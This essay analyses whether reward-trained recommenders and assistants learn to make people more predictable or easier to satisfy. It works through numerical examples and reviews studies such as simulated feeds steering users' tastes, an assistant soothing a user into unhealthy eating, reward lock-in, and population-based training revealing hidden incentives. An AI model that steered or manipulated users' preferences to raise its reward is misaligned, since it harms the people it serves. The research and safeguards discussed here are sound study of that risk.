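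Learning to influence someone can cause lasting losses. In *Influential Bandits*, Sato and Ito (2025) let each choice raise or lower the later losses from all the options. The standard algorithm can do very badly even without noise, because it updates its estimate only for the option it has just tried, though that choice also changed the others. Sato and Ito also prove that for every algorithm there is some problem where regret grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. In their example, a single wrong first choice adds about 1/4 to the loss at every later step, even if all the later choices are right. If a feed experiments on Ruth to find out what steadies her, K must include such damage.

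Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, designed a system to increase the share of a population that prefers a chosen option. In one version of their model, people's preferences become more rigid with every recommendation, so early recommendations have the largest effect. The best policy sometimes shows people an item they like less, because a disliked recommendation can push them towards the alternative. This system aims to spread a particular preference, whereas Russell's feed would change preferences only to get more clicks.

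### Would the gain be too small to matter?

Freitas-Groff was doubtful about present algorithms because he expected the gain to be small compared with noise and with the reward from showing people what they already like.

K is the reward from serving Ruth's present tastes that the feed gives up tonight in order to change her. He is right whenever K is above the limit, which for a myopic feed means whenever K is above zero. But a small gain can outweigh a larger sacrifice if it lasts. Suppose that a video reduces the feed's reward by 0.05 tonight and adds 0.01 on every later evening. The video is worth showing if γ is above about 0.83. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.99, about twenty times what the feed gives up. If only 30 per cent of the gain survived from one evening to the next, however, the limit would be about 0.014, and the feed would do better to serve her present tastes.

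Sometimes a feed gives up nothing by stabilizing Ruth's preferences. If the video she most wants tonight also makes them more stable, K is zero and even a myopic feed will play it.

Noisier readings make stabilizing more valuable because they leave the feed with more uncertainty. If r rises from 1 to 4 in the tracking example, slowing the drift saves about 0.78 an evening instead of 0.5. But noisy rewards make it harder to discover that stabilizing works. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 from evening to evening, detecting a saving of 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 20,000 evenings in each of the two groups compared. Ruth alone would need 55 years to supply one group, while a platform with millions of users could collect both in a single night.

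Freitas-Groff's objection is strong against a system that learns from one person or looks only a few steps ahead. It is weaker against a company that tests long-running policies on a large population, if the effect on people lasts. Even then, a test can only compare policies that somebody has already built. For training to find the strategy by itself, it must trace small later gains back to particular videos among the hundreds that a person sees. That is harder than the problem facing a robot that learns to stabilize a single partner.

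## How does making someone predictable differ from making them easy to satisfy?

Whenever steadying Ruth paid in the earlier examples, the feed gained because it missed less often. A feed can also gain if each well-chosen video brings in more, and Ruth need not become any easier to predict for that to happen. The reward equals the ceiling, which the feed would earn if it always knew her preference, minus the cost of uncertainty. So any change in the reward has two parts:

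change in reward = change in ceiling − change in cost of uncertainty

Making someone predictable reduces the reward lost to uncertainty, while making them easy to satisfy raises the maximum possible reward. Russell's argument assumes that a predictable person yields more reward than an unpredictable one. That assumption fails if making the person predictable lowers the maximum by as much as it reduces the loss.

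### Viewers who bring in different amounts

Suppose a feed's reward is its advertising income in pence. It has two kinds of viewer in equal numbers and can't tell them apart. An A-lover wants cookery and brings in 1 when the feed plays it. A B-lover wants football and brings in 0.5 when the feed plays it, because advertisers pay less to reach B-lovers. A viewer who is shown the other kind of programme brings in nothing.

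Playing cookery to everyone earns an average reward of 0.5 and playing football earns 0.25, so the feed plays cookery. With perfect information about what each viewer wants, it would earn a maximum of 0.75, so perfect learning is worth 0.25.

If the feed turned everyone into an A-lover, its reward would rise from 0.5 to 1. Half of that gain would come from the ceiling rising by 0.25, and half from the loss from uncertainty falling by 0.25. If it turned everyone into a B-lover, they would be just as predictable, but the feed would still earn 0.5, because the ceiling and the loss from uncertainty would both fall by 0.25. A feed that had already learned who was who would drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

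Shifting viewers only partway to football is worse still. With one A-lover for every two B-lovers, the feed earns only a third of a penny, whichever subject it plays. These viewers are slightly easier to predict than before, since the entropy of their preferences has fallen from 1 bit to 0.92, but the cost of uncertainty has risen from a quarter of a penny to a third.

The reward can also rise while people stay just as hard to predict. Suppose viewers become less choosy and sit through an extra advertisement, worth 0.2, before every video, including the ones they then abandon. Every reward rises by 0.2, and so does the ceiling, but the reward lost to uncertainty stays at 0.25.

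*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troubling case of lowered standards. Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well, even if she later asks for junk food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it gets more reward by soothing her worries than by encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy eating. The assistant gets more reward because she no longer minds eating badly, without necessarily getting better at predicting what she will order.

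Indifference is a more extreme case. Suppose viewers start watching whatever is on, and the reward is 0.9 each time. If the feed showed them two thumbnails, they would pick at random, so nobody could predict their choices better than chance. But a wrong guess would no longer reduce the reward, so the reward lost to uncertainty would be zero. That loss can reach zero either because the feed no longer guesses wrong or because wrong guesses don't matter.

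| Viewers | Reward | Ceiling | Cost of uncertainty | Uncertainty about what they would pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A-lovers, half B-lovers | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| The same viewers, after perfect learning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| All A-lovers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All B-lovers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half and half, less choosy | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| All indifferent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 bit |

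Predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for high reward, because the indifferent viewers bring in 0.9 without being predictable and the predictable B-lovers bring in only 0.5.

Predictability can also be a by-product. A feed with complete data on every viewer's preference would still gain 0.25 by turning the B-lovers into A-lovers. All its viewers would then be perfectly predictable, but none of the gain would have come from their predictability. So an increase in how predictable people are on a real platform is, by itself, weak evidence that the platform's algorithm gained from making them more predictable.

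### Telling the system what people want

One way to separate the two motives is to tell the system each person's true preference before it chooses. It then has nothing left to guess, so it gains nothing from making people more predictable, but it keeps any gain from making them easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues study only this second situation, since their model assumes that the system knows people's preferences and how its actions change them. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure gives the system a reward of -100. But that exposure also makes him a believer, so each later one gives a reward of 100. Steering him produces a net gain from the third step onwards, even though the system knew everything about him from the start.

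Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a single action moves the person permanently from one to the other. If the best average reward available after the move is higher than the best available without it, then a system that adds up its rewards as they come does best by making the move, provided it looks far enough ahead. The condition compares the highest average reward available under each set of preferences when the system knows what they are. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because it shows that the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty about what people want.

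*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which only predictability is at stake. A program has to predict two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for the first is above 0.5, the second will be exactly 0 at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the second number's variance from the expected loss one step later. A program that gives the next step's loss full weight therefore gains whenever that variance is more than 0.25. If it could see both numbers beforehand, its loss would be zero whether or not the second number varied, so it would have no reason to skew its guess for the first.

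The information has to be up to date, though, because a feed that receives Ruth's preferences a day late can still increase its reward by making them more stable.

A platform can't look up people's true preferences, but it could approximate the test by letting a random group of viewers choose between thumbnails while the feed chooses for everyone else. In the example, the choosers would bring in 0.75 each and the others 0.5. If steering then turned everyone into an A-lover, both groups would bring in 1. The rise among the choosers measures the change in how much reward the platform could get if it knew everyone's preferences. The narrowing of the gap between the groups measures how much less reward is lost to uncertainty. The estimate would be rough, because people click on things they don't want and having a choice may itself change how much they watch.

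Ordinary viewing records are a poorer guide because it is hard to tell whether an algorithm has learned about its users or changed them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out this difficulty.

### Where people end up

If every taste brings in the same amount, a feed that gains only from predictability gains as much by making Ruth always want football as by making her always want cookery. It will therefore do whichever is easier, which will often mean keeping her tastes close to what they already are. By contrast, a feed that gains from the ceiling pulls people towards particular tastes, as with the A-lovers.

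The difference affects which safeguards would detect the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from those expected under a baseline policy. It measures the distance between the preferences expected at a given time under the system's policy and under the baseline. Such a limit would detect a feed that turned B-lovers into A-lovers, but could miss one that only made Ruth's interests change less often. If she still likes six subjects equally but now stays with each for a month, her chance of wanting cookery on a randomly chosen date remains one in six.

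A system that keeps a person's preferences fixed doesn't necessarily gain from predictability. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that scores everything by the preferences a person had at the start. If Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it brings him back. They call the result "reward lock-in". It resembles making Bob more predictable, but it happens even when the system knows his preferences perfectly.

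A program can also make users easier to satisfy without moving them all toward the same preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a program that made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own. With left-leaning users, the program used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to find out what they liked, then showed them mainly right-wing posts, and showed them left-wing posts for most of the second half. It did the reverse with right-leaning users.

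The two groups moved apart, which suggests that the program's reward didn't depend on which side users ended up on. In both cases, it gained from strengthening their tastes. Left- and right-leaning users started with a 30 or 40 per cent chance of clicking on a post from their own side, and the simulation allowed this to rise to 75 per cent, so stronger tastes raised the maximum click rate. The timing supports this explanation, because most of the steering came after the program had identified which way the user leaned. But the gain in reward can't have been large, since Kasirzadeh and Evans got similar totals from a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best.

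### What better questions would fix

If a feed steers people because it can't tell what they want, asking them reduces what it gains by steering. Suppose the feed with the A-lovers and B-lovers can see where each viewer's cursor rests, and the cursor indicates the viewer's preference correctly four times in five. The feed now earns 0.6 instead of 0.5, so turning everyone into an A-lover would add 0.4 instead of 0.5. Of that 0.4, 0.15 comes from uncertainty and 0.25 from the ceiling. If viewers choose between thumbnails themselves, the feed earns 0.75, and steering would add only the 0.25 from the ceiling, which no better way of asking could reduce.

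The remaining gain can be enough to make steering worthwhile. Suppose the feed has a film that brings in no reward tonight but permanently turns any B-lover into an A-lover. If the feed can't tell viewers apart, it has to show the film to everyone, losing 0.5 per viewer tonight to gain 0.5 per viewer on every later evening. If it can tell them apart, it shows the film only to B-lovers, with the same loss and gain for each of them. Either way, showing the film is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. If B-lovers had brought in 1, as A-lovers do, a feed that could tell viewers apart would have no reason to show the film.

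Better knowledge of viewers can even strengthen the case for steering them. Suppose a feed serves two equally common kinds of viewer with mild tastes, who each yield a reward of 0.6 for their own subject and 0.5 for the other. If the feed can't tell them apart, its average reward is 0.55. Now suppose their tastes became so strong that they yielded 1 for their own subject and nothing for the other. A feed that could identify each viewer's favourite would see its reward rise from 0.6 to 1, but the reward of one that couldn't would fall from 0.55 to 0.5, because its wrong guesses would now yield nothing. Stronger tastes therefore increase reward only if the feed can tell which viewer has which taste. This would explain why the program in the political simulation profiled people before it polarized them.

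*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends learning what each individual wants but warns about the same danger. A model that understood a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could work out which arguments would persuade them, and might then gradually shift their preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. In the example, knowledge of a person made steering them more rewarding, but it may also make steering them easier.

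Limiting a company's power to change people would limit what it gains from making them either more predictable or easier to satisfy. *Performative Power* (2022) proves that a firm with little of this power can't earn much more by taking account of how its choices will change people than by optimizing for people as its existing data show them. This holds whether the change would make people more predictable or easier to satisfy. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), personalization increases this power, while outside options reduce it. Competition between just two platforms reduces it to zero if their services are perfect substitutes, though a user with years of history and friends on one site has no perfect substitute for it.

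### How the two ideas came to be treated as one

Papers on the subject often switch between the two ideas without comment. Carroll and colleagues cite *Human Compatible* for the claim that AI systems optimized for people's future preferences will try to make them "easier to satisfy", but the book's best-known sentence on the subject uses "more predictable". Russell wrote the book and co-wrote the paper, so he may not see much difference between the two.

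He also worked with Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). The abstract's example of manipulation is changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. According to the accompanying video's description, the system will shift preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

In one introduction, Krueger and colleagues describe both a recommender that scores better by changing its users so that "predictions are easier to make" and a system that alters people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. They also mention that a system can change its audience by driving some people away, without changing anybody's mind. The resulting score can be misleading, as the example of the A-lovers shows. When 50 viewers of each kind all watch cookery, the feed earns 50 pence an evening. If the B-lovers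 leave, the average per viewer rises from 0.5 to 1 penny, but the total is still 50 pence, and the company has lost the 25 pence it could have earned by learning who they were.

A fuller paper by the same four researchers, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), gives two possible reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. There may be more content for those tastes, and people with a strong taste for one type of content may engage more than people with neutral tastes.

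Both reasons concern the ceiling. Suppose Ruth loves tool repair and the site gets three new repair videos a week. A feed that plays one new video each evening can please her on at most three evenings a week, however well it knows her. If she comes to prefer true crime, and there is a new episode every day, the feed can please her every evening. A strong taste also earns the feed more reward than a mild one when the feed already knows the taste, as in the example of the mild and strong viewers.

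Their simulation includes neither reason, because it spreads content evenly over all tastes and gives every taste the same strength. They say they want to show the incentive to make users more predictable, so they make people with some tastes choose less randomly than people with others. This choice noise limits how much engagement a system can get from a user. By my calculation from their formula, a simulated user who picks from an even mix of content gives about 45 per cent of the maximum engagement at one of the two favoured tastes and about 86 per cent at the other. A system that knew both users' tastes exactly would still gain by moving people from the first taste to the second. Less random choices also reveal a person's taste more quickly, so some of the gain may come from reduced uncertainty, but the design doesn't separate that part from the rest.

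## Have systems trained for reward been shown to do it?

Systems trained for reward have moved simulated people toward tastes that make them easier to predict. The best-known case is the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, in which people with some tastes choose less randomly than people with others. Between 2019 and 2023, other researchers trained robots, feeds and a simple forecasting program that could raise their reward by changing a partner, an audience or a random number. These experiments test the last of the four premises in Russell's argument, that systems learn through training to exploit the gain from predictability. An experiment supports this premise only if its designers did not ask for predictability and the system gained from predictability itself rather than from something that came with it.

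### A circle of tastes

In the simulation, every taste is a direction on a circle, and so is every item of content. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's current taste. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles and −1 for an item on the opposite side. Users start with tastes clustered around 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the feed offers a slate, which is a mixture of items centred on one part of the circle, and the user picks one. The chance that she picks an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by

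e^(β × engagement)

so a larger β means less choice noise. Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 at 80 degrees and to 4 at 270 degrees.

The feed's slates also change the simulated users' tastes. Each user expects future slates to look like an exaggerated version of the present one and tends to adopt tastes that such slates would satisfy. Most users drift towards 80 degrees when the feed recommends at random, but a feed that chooses its slates can draw them to 270 degrees instead.

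Carroll and colleagues used the same method to train two feeds, a myopic one with a discount factor of 0 and a long-horizon one with a discount factor of 0.99. Over the ten steps, the myopic feed earned 5.71 out of a possible 10, and the long-horizon feed earned 7.49. Both pushed users towards 270 degrees, but the long-horizon feed pushed much harder and clustered them tightly around one spot.

If the same choices are judged by users' initial tastes instead, the myopic feed scores 1.99 and the long-horizon feed −0.08. An item at 270 degrees gives a user whose taste is at 130 degrees an engagement of −0.77, so in the later steps the long-horizon feed was showing users things they would originally have disliked.

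A standard training method can therefore find this kind of strategy without being told to look for it, and here it did so in less than half an hour on a laptop. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that this may not hold in real settings. They built in the reward for moving people to the quieter region. They also made every user pick something from every slate, so nobody could get bored and leave.

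### Was the feed uncertain, or was the new taste easier?

The earlier calculation for an even mix of content showed that a feed gains from less choice noise even when it has an exact estimate of a user's taste. If the feed centres its slate on that taste, its reward is about 0.74 a step for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.89 for a user at 270 degrees, so moving her from 80 to 270 degrees adds about 0.15 a step.

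Suppose the feed aims its slate 60 degrees away from the user's taste. She yields only 0.59 if her taste is at 80 degrees, but still yields 0.87 at 270 degrees, because there she reliably picks out the items that suit her. Moving her from 80 to 270 degrees is now worth 0.28 a step. A little over half of that comes from the higher maximum, and the rest from losing less to uncertainty.

Sixty degrees is a large miss in this simulation because the feed's six slates were about 60 degrees apart, so one of them was usually within 30 degrees of any taste. Carroll and colleagues also gave the feed the best estimate of each user's taste that could be made from her choices. Most of the feed's gain probably came from the easier taste.

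A cleaner design would scale engagement so that a well-aimed slate earned the same reward whatever the user's taste. Missing by 60 degrees would still lose about a fifth of the reward for a user whose taste is at 80 degrees, and less than 3 per cent for one at 270. Moving people would then increase the feed's reward only to the extent that its estimate of their tastes was uncertain.

The original result still supports a loose reading of Russell's claim. Training led the system to move people to where their choices were more predictable, because doing so brought in more reward. The result gives much weaker support to the idea that a feed changes people because it lacks information about what they want.

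### A penalty for changing people

Carroll and colleagues also trained feeds with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from two baselines. The first is the user's initial taste. The second, which they call her natural preferences, is the taste she would have developed under a feed that recommended at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

The penalty for an item is the engagement it gives under the user's present taste minus the engagement it would have given under the baseline taste. Write r for the engagement under her present taste, r₀ under her initial taste and rₙ under her natural one. If each penalty has a weight of 1/3, the feed maximizes

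r − (r − r₀)/3 − (r − rₙ)/3 = (r + r₀ + rₙ)/3

which is the average of the three scores. Take a user who started at 130 degrees and would have drifted to 80 under a random feed. If the feed has moved her to 270 degrees and she picks an item there, the scores are 1, −0.77 and −0.98, and the average is −0.25. If she is still at 130 degrees and picks an item that matches her taste, the scores are 1, 1 and 0.64, and the average is 0.88.

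The results over ten steps were as follows:

| Feed | Scored by current taste | Scored by initial taste | Scored by natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalized long-horizon feed got 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalized one. Carroll and colleagues call the sacrifice slight, which seems fairer if the penalized feed is compared with the myopic one. The penalized feed has by far the highest total across the three columns, 16.05 against 6.33 for the unpenalized long-horizon feed. This is weak evidence that it served people well, because it was trained to maximize that total.

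I would not read much into the myopic feed's higher engagement under the penalty, because Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

The penalty doesn't measure predictability. If a feed made Ruth choose less randomly without changing her taste, she would pick items closer to her taste and all three scores would rise. The penalty worked in the simulation because 270 degrees is far from where users began. A feed that moved them a short distance, to a point where their choices were less random, would have incurred only a small penalty.

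No platform can observe what a user's taste would have been under a random feed, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to estimate it from 7,500 simulated histories. A penalized feed trained on this model's simulated users reached a true total of 15.52, nearly as high as 16.05. But the model overestimated how well the unpenalized long-horizon feed matched users' initial tastes, giving it a score of 1.28 when the true score was −0.08.

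The model also has to assume a rule for how people choose, including how noisy their choices are for each taste. Its estimates held up when this rule was somewhat wrong but got worse as the error grew. On a real platform, researchers would be trying to measure this noise, among other things. If they assumed the wrong amount, they could mistake steadier clicking for a change of taste.

### Rewarding a robot for a steady partner

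Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, separated steadiness from ease much better, but they rewarded steadiness directly. Their robots meet the same partner many times. In most of their tasks, the partner follows one strategy throughout a meeting and may change it before the next, depending on what the robot did. The robot cannot observe the strategy. Its reward is

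(1 − w) × task reward − w × d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁)

where zⱼ is the robot's estimate of the partner's strategy at meeting j, and d is the distance between two strategies. In most of the tasks, d is simply 1 if the strategy has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Wang and colleagues set w to 1/2. The estimates come from a network that reads the record of the previous meeting and learns to predict the events and rewards of the next one.

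The experiments used seven simulated tasks, with partners that followed fixed rules. In four of them, a robot chases a hidden target on a circle. If the robot finishes a round inside the circle, the target jumps to its next position. If the robot finishes outside, the target can stay put. The target has three possible positions in one version, eight in another and a continuous range in a third. In the fourth, called the unequal circle, the robot starts near two positions where the target will not settle and farther from one where it will. The other three tasks involve a robot arm reaching for one of three places on a table, a fast car overtaking a slow one, and a listener following a speaker's signals.

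In the driving task, a hazard blocks the middle of three lanes. If the robot moves left early enough, the slower car moves right the next time they meet. Otherwise, the slower car cuts into whichever lane the robot used last time. Wang and colleagues report that only their method learned to avoid every collision. In the unequal circle task, their robot learned to keep the target steady, while the rival methods kept chasing it between the two nearby positions.

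These partners change often, but most are not hard to predict if you know their rules. A robot that had worked out the slower car's rule could have avoided the car by switching lanes every time. Keeping the partner steady meant the robot didn't have to learn such rules, which is the benefit Wang and colleagues had in mind. As with Ruth, slow learning is a reason to steer only until the system has learned to predict its partner.

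For comparison, Wang and colleagues also told one robot, the Oracle, the partner's true strategy. In the three-position circle and the robot-arm task, the Oracle did as well as the robot with the added reward, without needing to keep the partner's strategy steady, because it knew where the target was and could follow it.

The Oracle did worse in the speaker-listener task, where a listener has to reach one of three places and a speaker who knows the right one sends it a signal. If the listener has not passed near the speaker, the speaker changes its code with probability 0.5. By about the 250th meeting, the robot with the added reward had learned to detour past the speaker, which kept the code from changing, and it then learned to read the code. The Oracle could see which code the speaker was using but still had to learn what the signals meant under each one.

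A rival method, from *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), also found the detour in this task, at around the 1,250th meeting, but then dropped it. The method counts reward over many meetings but adds none for steadiness. It dropped the detour because stabilizing the speaker lowered task reward at first. A steady code brings no benefit until the listener has learned to read it.

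This is a problem for the fourth premise. In the earlier calculations, a feed gave up some reward one evening and began to benefit the next. Here the benefits depended on further learning, and training eliminated the strategy before they arrived.

The results also depended on the weight w. In the three-position circle, the robot learned to keep the target steady only when w was at least about 0.4. With a smaller weight, it also earned less on the task itself, so training for the task alone had missed a strategy that would have improved performance on it. When w was above about 0.8, the robot kept the target steady but neglected to get close to it.

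Wang and colleagues also describe when stabilizing a partner should not reduce the robot's long-run reward. The partner must be able to settle on a strategy that is at least as valuable as any other to a robot that responds as well as possible. In most of their tasks, all partner strategies are equally valuable, so the robot does not gain by moving its partner to an easier one.

Stabilizing can increase reward even when this condition fails. The feed in the earlier example received 0.5 because it could not tell A-lovers from B-lovers. If B-lovers had yielded 0.9 instead of 0.5, turning everyone into a B-lover would have increased its reward by 0.4, even though A-lovers still yielded more.

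### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with no task reward. An agent alternates between building a statistical model of what it has encountered and learning to seek out situations that are likely under that model. These agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, and to escape enemies in a maze. Falling and being caught are disruptive events, so an agent that avoids surprises will often avoid them. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding the reward for likely situations to an ordinary task reward could speed up learning.

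*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the idea to a simulated energy-control task. The best results came from adding a surprise term to the usual reward, with a weight of about 0.12. Energy use then became more regular than under the same training method without the surprise term.

Surprise-minimizing agents earn their extra reward for something different than Wang and colleagues' robots do. If Ruth likes only cookery and football but switches between them at random, a surprise-minimizing system would get a high reward from her because both subjects soon become familiar. Wang and colleagues' robot would lose reward at every switch. The first reward therefore favours narrowing a person's interests, while the second favours stabilizing their behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the surprise-minimizing agent often failed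 to stabilize its partner.

Designers can evidently train a system to seek predictability, and the result is sometimes useful. But all these systems sought it because their designers had put it in the reward, so they are little evidence of whether a feed trained on clicks would learn to do the same.

### Influence for other gains

Xie and colleagues' method learned to influence its partners in other settings. In one experiment, two real robot arms played air hockey. The opponent aimed away from wherever the learning robot had last blocked the puck, and the learning robot used this to get the opponent to aim where it could block best. Some shots are easier to block than others even when the robot knows they are coming, so the robot gained from facing easier shots rather than from making its opponent more predictable.

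*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) extended the approach to people. Its robot pushes blocks across a table, and a person stacks them into a tower. One person may put the nearest block at the bottom, while another puts it at the top. The robot has to learn how the person responds and then arrange the blocks so that the person builds the tower that earns the robot reward. In the user study, it succeeded in fewer than 35 interactions.

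Someone who builds the same tower every time has become more predictable, but the robot was rewarded for the tower rather than for the person's predictability. The method also doesn't depend on people staying the same. Parekh and colleagues trained the robot with partners who responded in different ways, and it learned from recent interactions how the current partner was responding, then used what it learned to steer that partner.

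In the political simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the program gained by strengthening people's tastes, as the earlier account of its timing suggested, but predictability would have been a poor guide to its reward. When a strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing posts rose from 40 per cent to the maximum of 75, her response to such a post became more predictable, with its entropy falling from 0.97 bits to 0.81. But her response to right-wing posts was even more predictable, at 0.47 bits, because she ignored nine out of ten of them, and so those posts earned the program very little reward.

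The simulation is better evidence of how reliably training finds a steering strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the program several times and got nearly the same policy each time, even though their crude alternative earned similar rewards. The program also used the strategy on simulated users who were not in its training, including one who already clicked on half of left-wing posts at the start. It did not steer centrists, because it had no useful way to change their tastes.

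The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each choice will eventually bring. They chose it because, with enough training, it is guaranteed to approach the best policy. The deep-learning versions that large platforms would need have no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows that steering was the best policy in a very small world, but it doesn't show whether a commercial system would find an equivalent policy.

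Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a definition that could apply outside their simulation. A system exploits its influence on users if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This comparison would detect a feed that made Ruth's tastes steadier as well as one that made them stronger, but it would not show which change had produced the reward.

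### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

The experiment that best isolates predictability is a number-guessing test by Krueger and colleagues, which does not involve a person. In it, a program could gain only by skewing one guess so that the other number stopped varying, and the designers did not add a reward for doing this.

When the program learned in the ordinary way, by making a small correction after each guess, it did not exploit this opportunity and so passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added another layer, called population-based training, in which several copies of the program learn side by side. At regular intervals, this layer replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the speed of learning. With this layer, programs often learned to make the skewed guess that stopped the other number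 from varying.

The ordinary corrections are each based on a single guess, and the best single guess is always 0, so they keep moving the program's guess back toward 0. The extra layer compares the copies at the end of an interval, when their earlier guesses have already taken effect. If a copy's guess has drifted above 0.5, its other number has stopped varying and its total error may be lower, so the layer is likely to reproduce it. The program is still trained to reduce the same error, but the selection now accounts for delayed effects.

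Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a program learns as if the incentive were not there, and "revealed" when the training method lets the program learn to act on it. A company that chooses between myopic feeds by their results over three months, as in the earlier example, adds a layer of selection much like theirs.

The second test shows that setting the discount factor to 0 may not be enough to make a program myopic either. A program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Defecting earns more reward now, while cooperating earns more in the next round, so a myopic program should always defect. Some programs trained with a discount factor of 0, including some that used Q-learning, still learned to cooperate. The gain from cooperating in this test doesn't come from predictability, but the result makes it harder to assume that a feed is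 myopic because its designers intended it to be.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site in which, by design, recommendations changed users under any training method. The experiment therefore measured how much drift the extra layer of population-based training added. With that layer, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the user base changed more for the same level of performance.

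The kind of gain that drove the drift is less clear. Krueger and colleagues introduce the problem with a feed that is rewarded for predicting clicks accurately, so predictability is itself the reward. That feed would do as well with someone who never clicks on anything as with someone who clicks on everything, whereas a feed rewarded for each click would gain only from the second person. Showing that a feed rewarded for accuracy makes its users predictable would therefore not show that a feed rewarded for clicks does the same.

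To hide the incentive again, the researchers rotated the programs through several copies of the environment, so that a program that changed one copy would move to another before it could benefit from the change. This worked in both small tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Chatbots trained on ratings

None of these experiments trained a chatbot on its users' ratings. Unlike Ruth's video feed, a chatbot can ask her what she wants. If she asks for a recipe, one question about what she feels like eating could remove most of the uncertainty about which recipe she would rate highly. Making her more predictable should therefore add little reward, unless the questions annoy her or she does not know the answer herself.

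Researchers could adapt the earlier thumbnail test to chatbots. They would let one group of users state their wishes at the start of each conversation and train a separate assistant on that group's ratings. If this assistant steered people much less than the original did, that would support Russell's account, provided that stating their wishes had not changed how people rated the assistant.

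## Do recommenders narrow people's tastes?

A feed can narrow what a user watches even when this doesn't increase its reward. It recommends what it predicts she will choose, she chooses from what it recommends, and its developers retrain it on her choices. This loop makes people look more predictable in a platform's records, so those records are weak evidence for Russell's claim until someone rules out the loop.

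Suppose that Ruth likes cookery and football equally. Each evening the feed shows her ten thumbnails and she picks one at random, so the feed gets one click whatever it shows. Over the first ten evenings she happens to pick cookery six times and football four. The feed then retrains, and it gives extra space to whatever it predicts she will choose. Say that it does this by squaring the counts. The ratio of 36 to 16 gives cookery 69 per cent of the thumbnails, which rounds to seven out of ten. If Ruth's picks follow the proportions on the screen and the feed retrains every ten evenings, the loop runs like this:

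| Evenings on record | Cookery picks so far | Football picks so far | Cookery thumbnails in the next slate of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| 40 | 29 | 11 | 9 |

After the fourth retraining, anyone who guessed every evening that Ruth would pick cookery would be right nine times in ten. She likes football as much as before, and if the feed showed her five thumbnails of each, she would go back to picking football half the time. The feed still gets one click an evening.

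The loop grows only because the feed shows Ruth a larger share of cookery than she has picked in the past. If six in ten thumbnails had been cookery, matching her past picks, she would on average have gone on picking it six times in ten. Her early run of cookery would have persisted without getting stronger.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) credits Jiang and co-authors (2019) with one of the earliest formal models of the loop between a recommender and its user. In that model, the interaction alone produced a "filter bubble", in which a person sees less and less outside what they already like.

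### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop with 100 users whose preferences could not change. Each user picked one new item per round, and ten new items appeared each round. Users chose items based on how much they expected to enjoy them, multiplied by a weight of n^(−0.8) for the item in place n of the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore had to appeal to a user about six times as much as the top item to be chosen over it.

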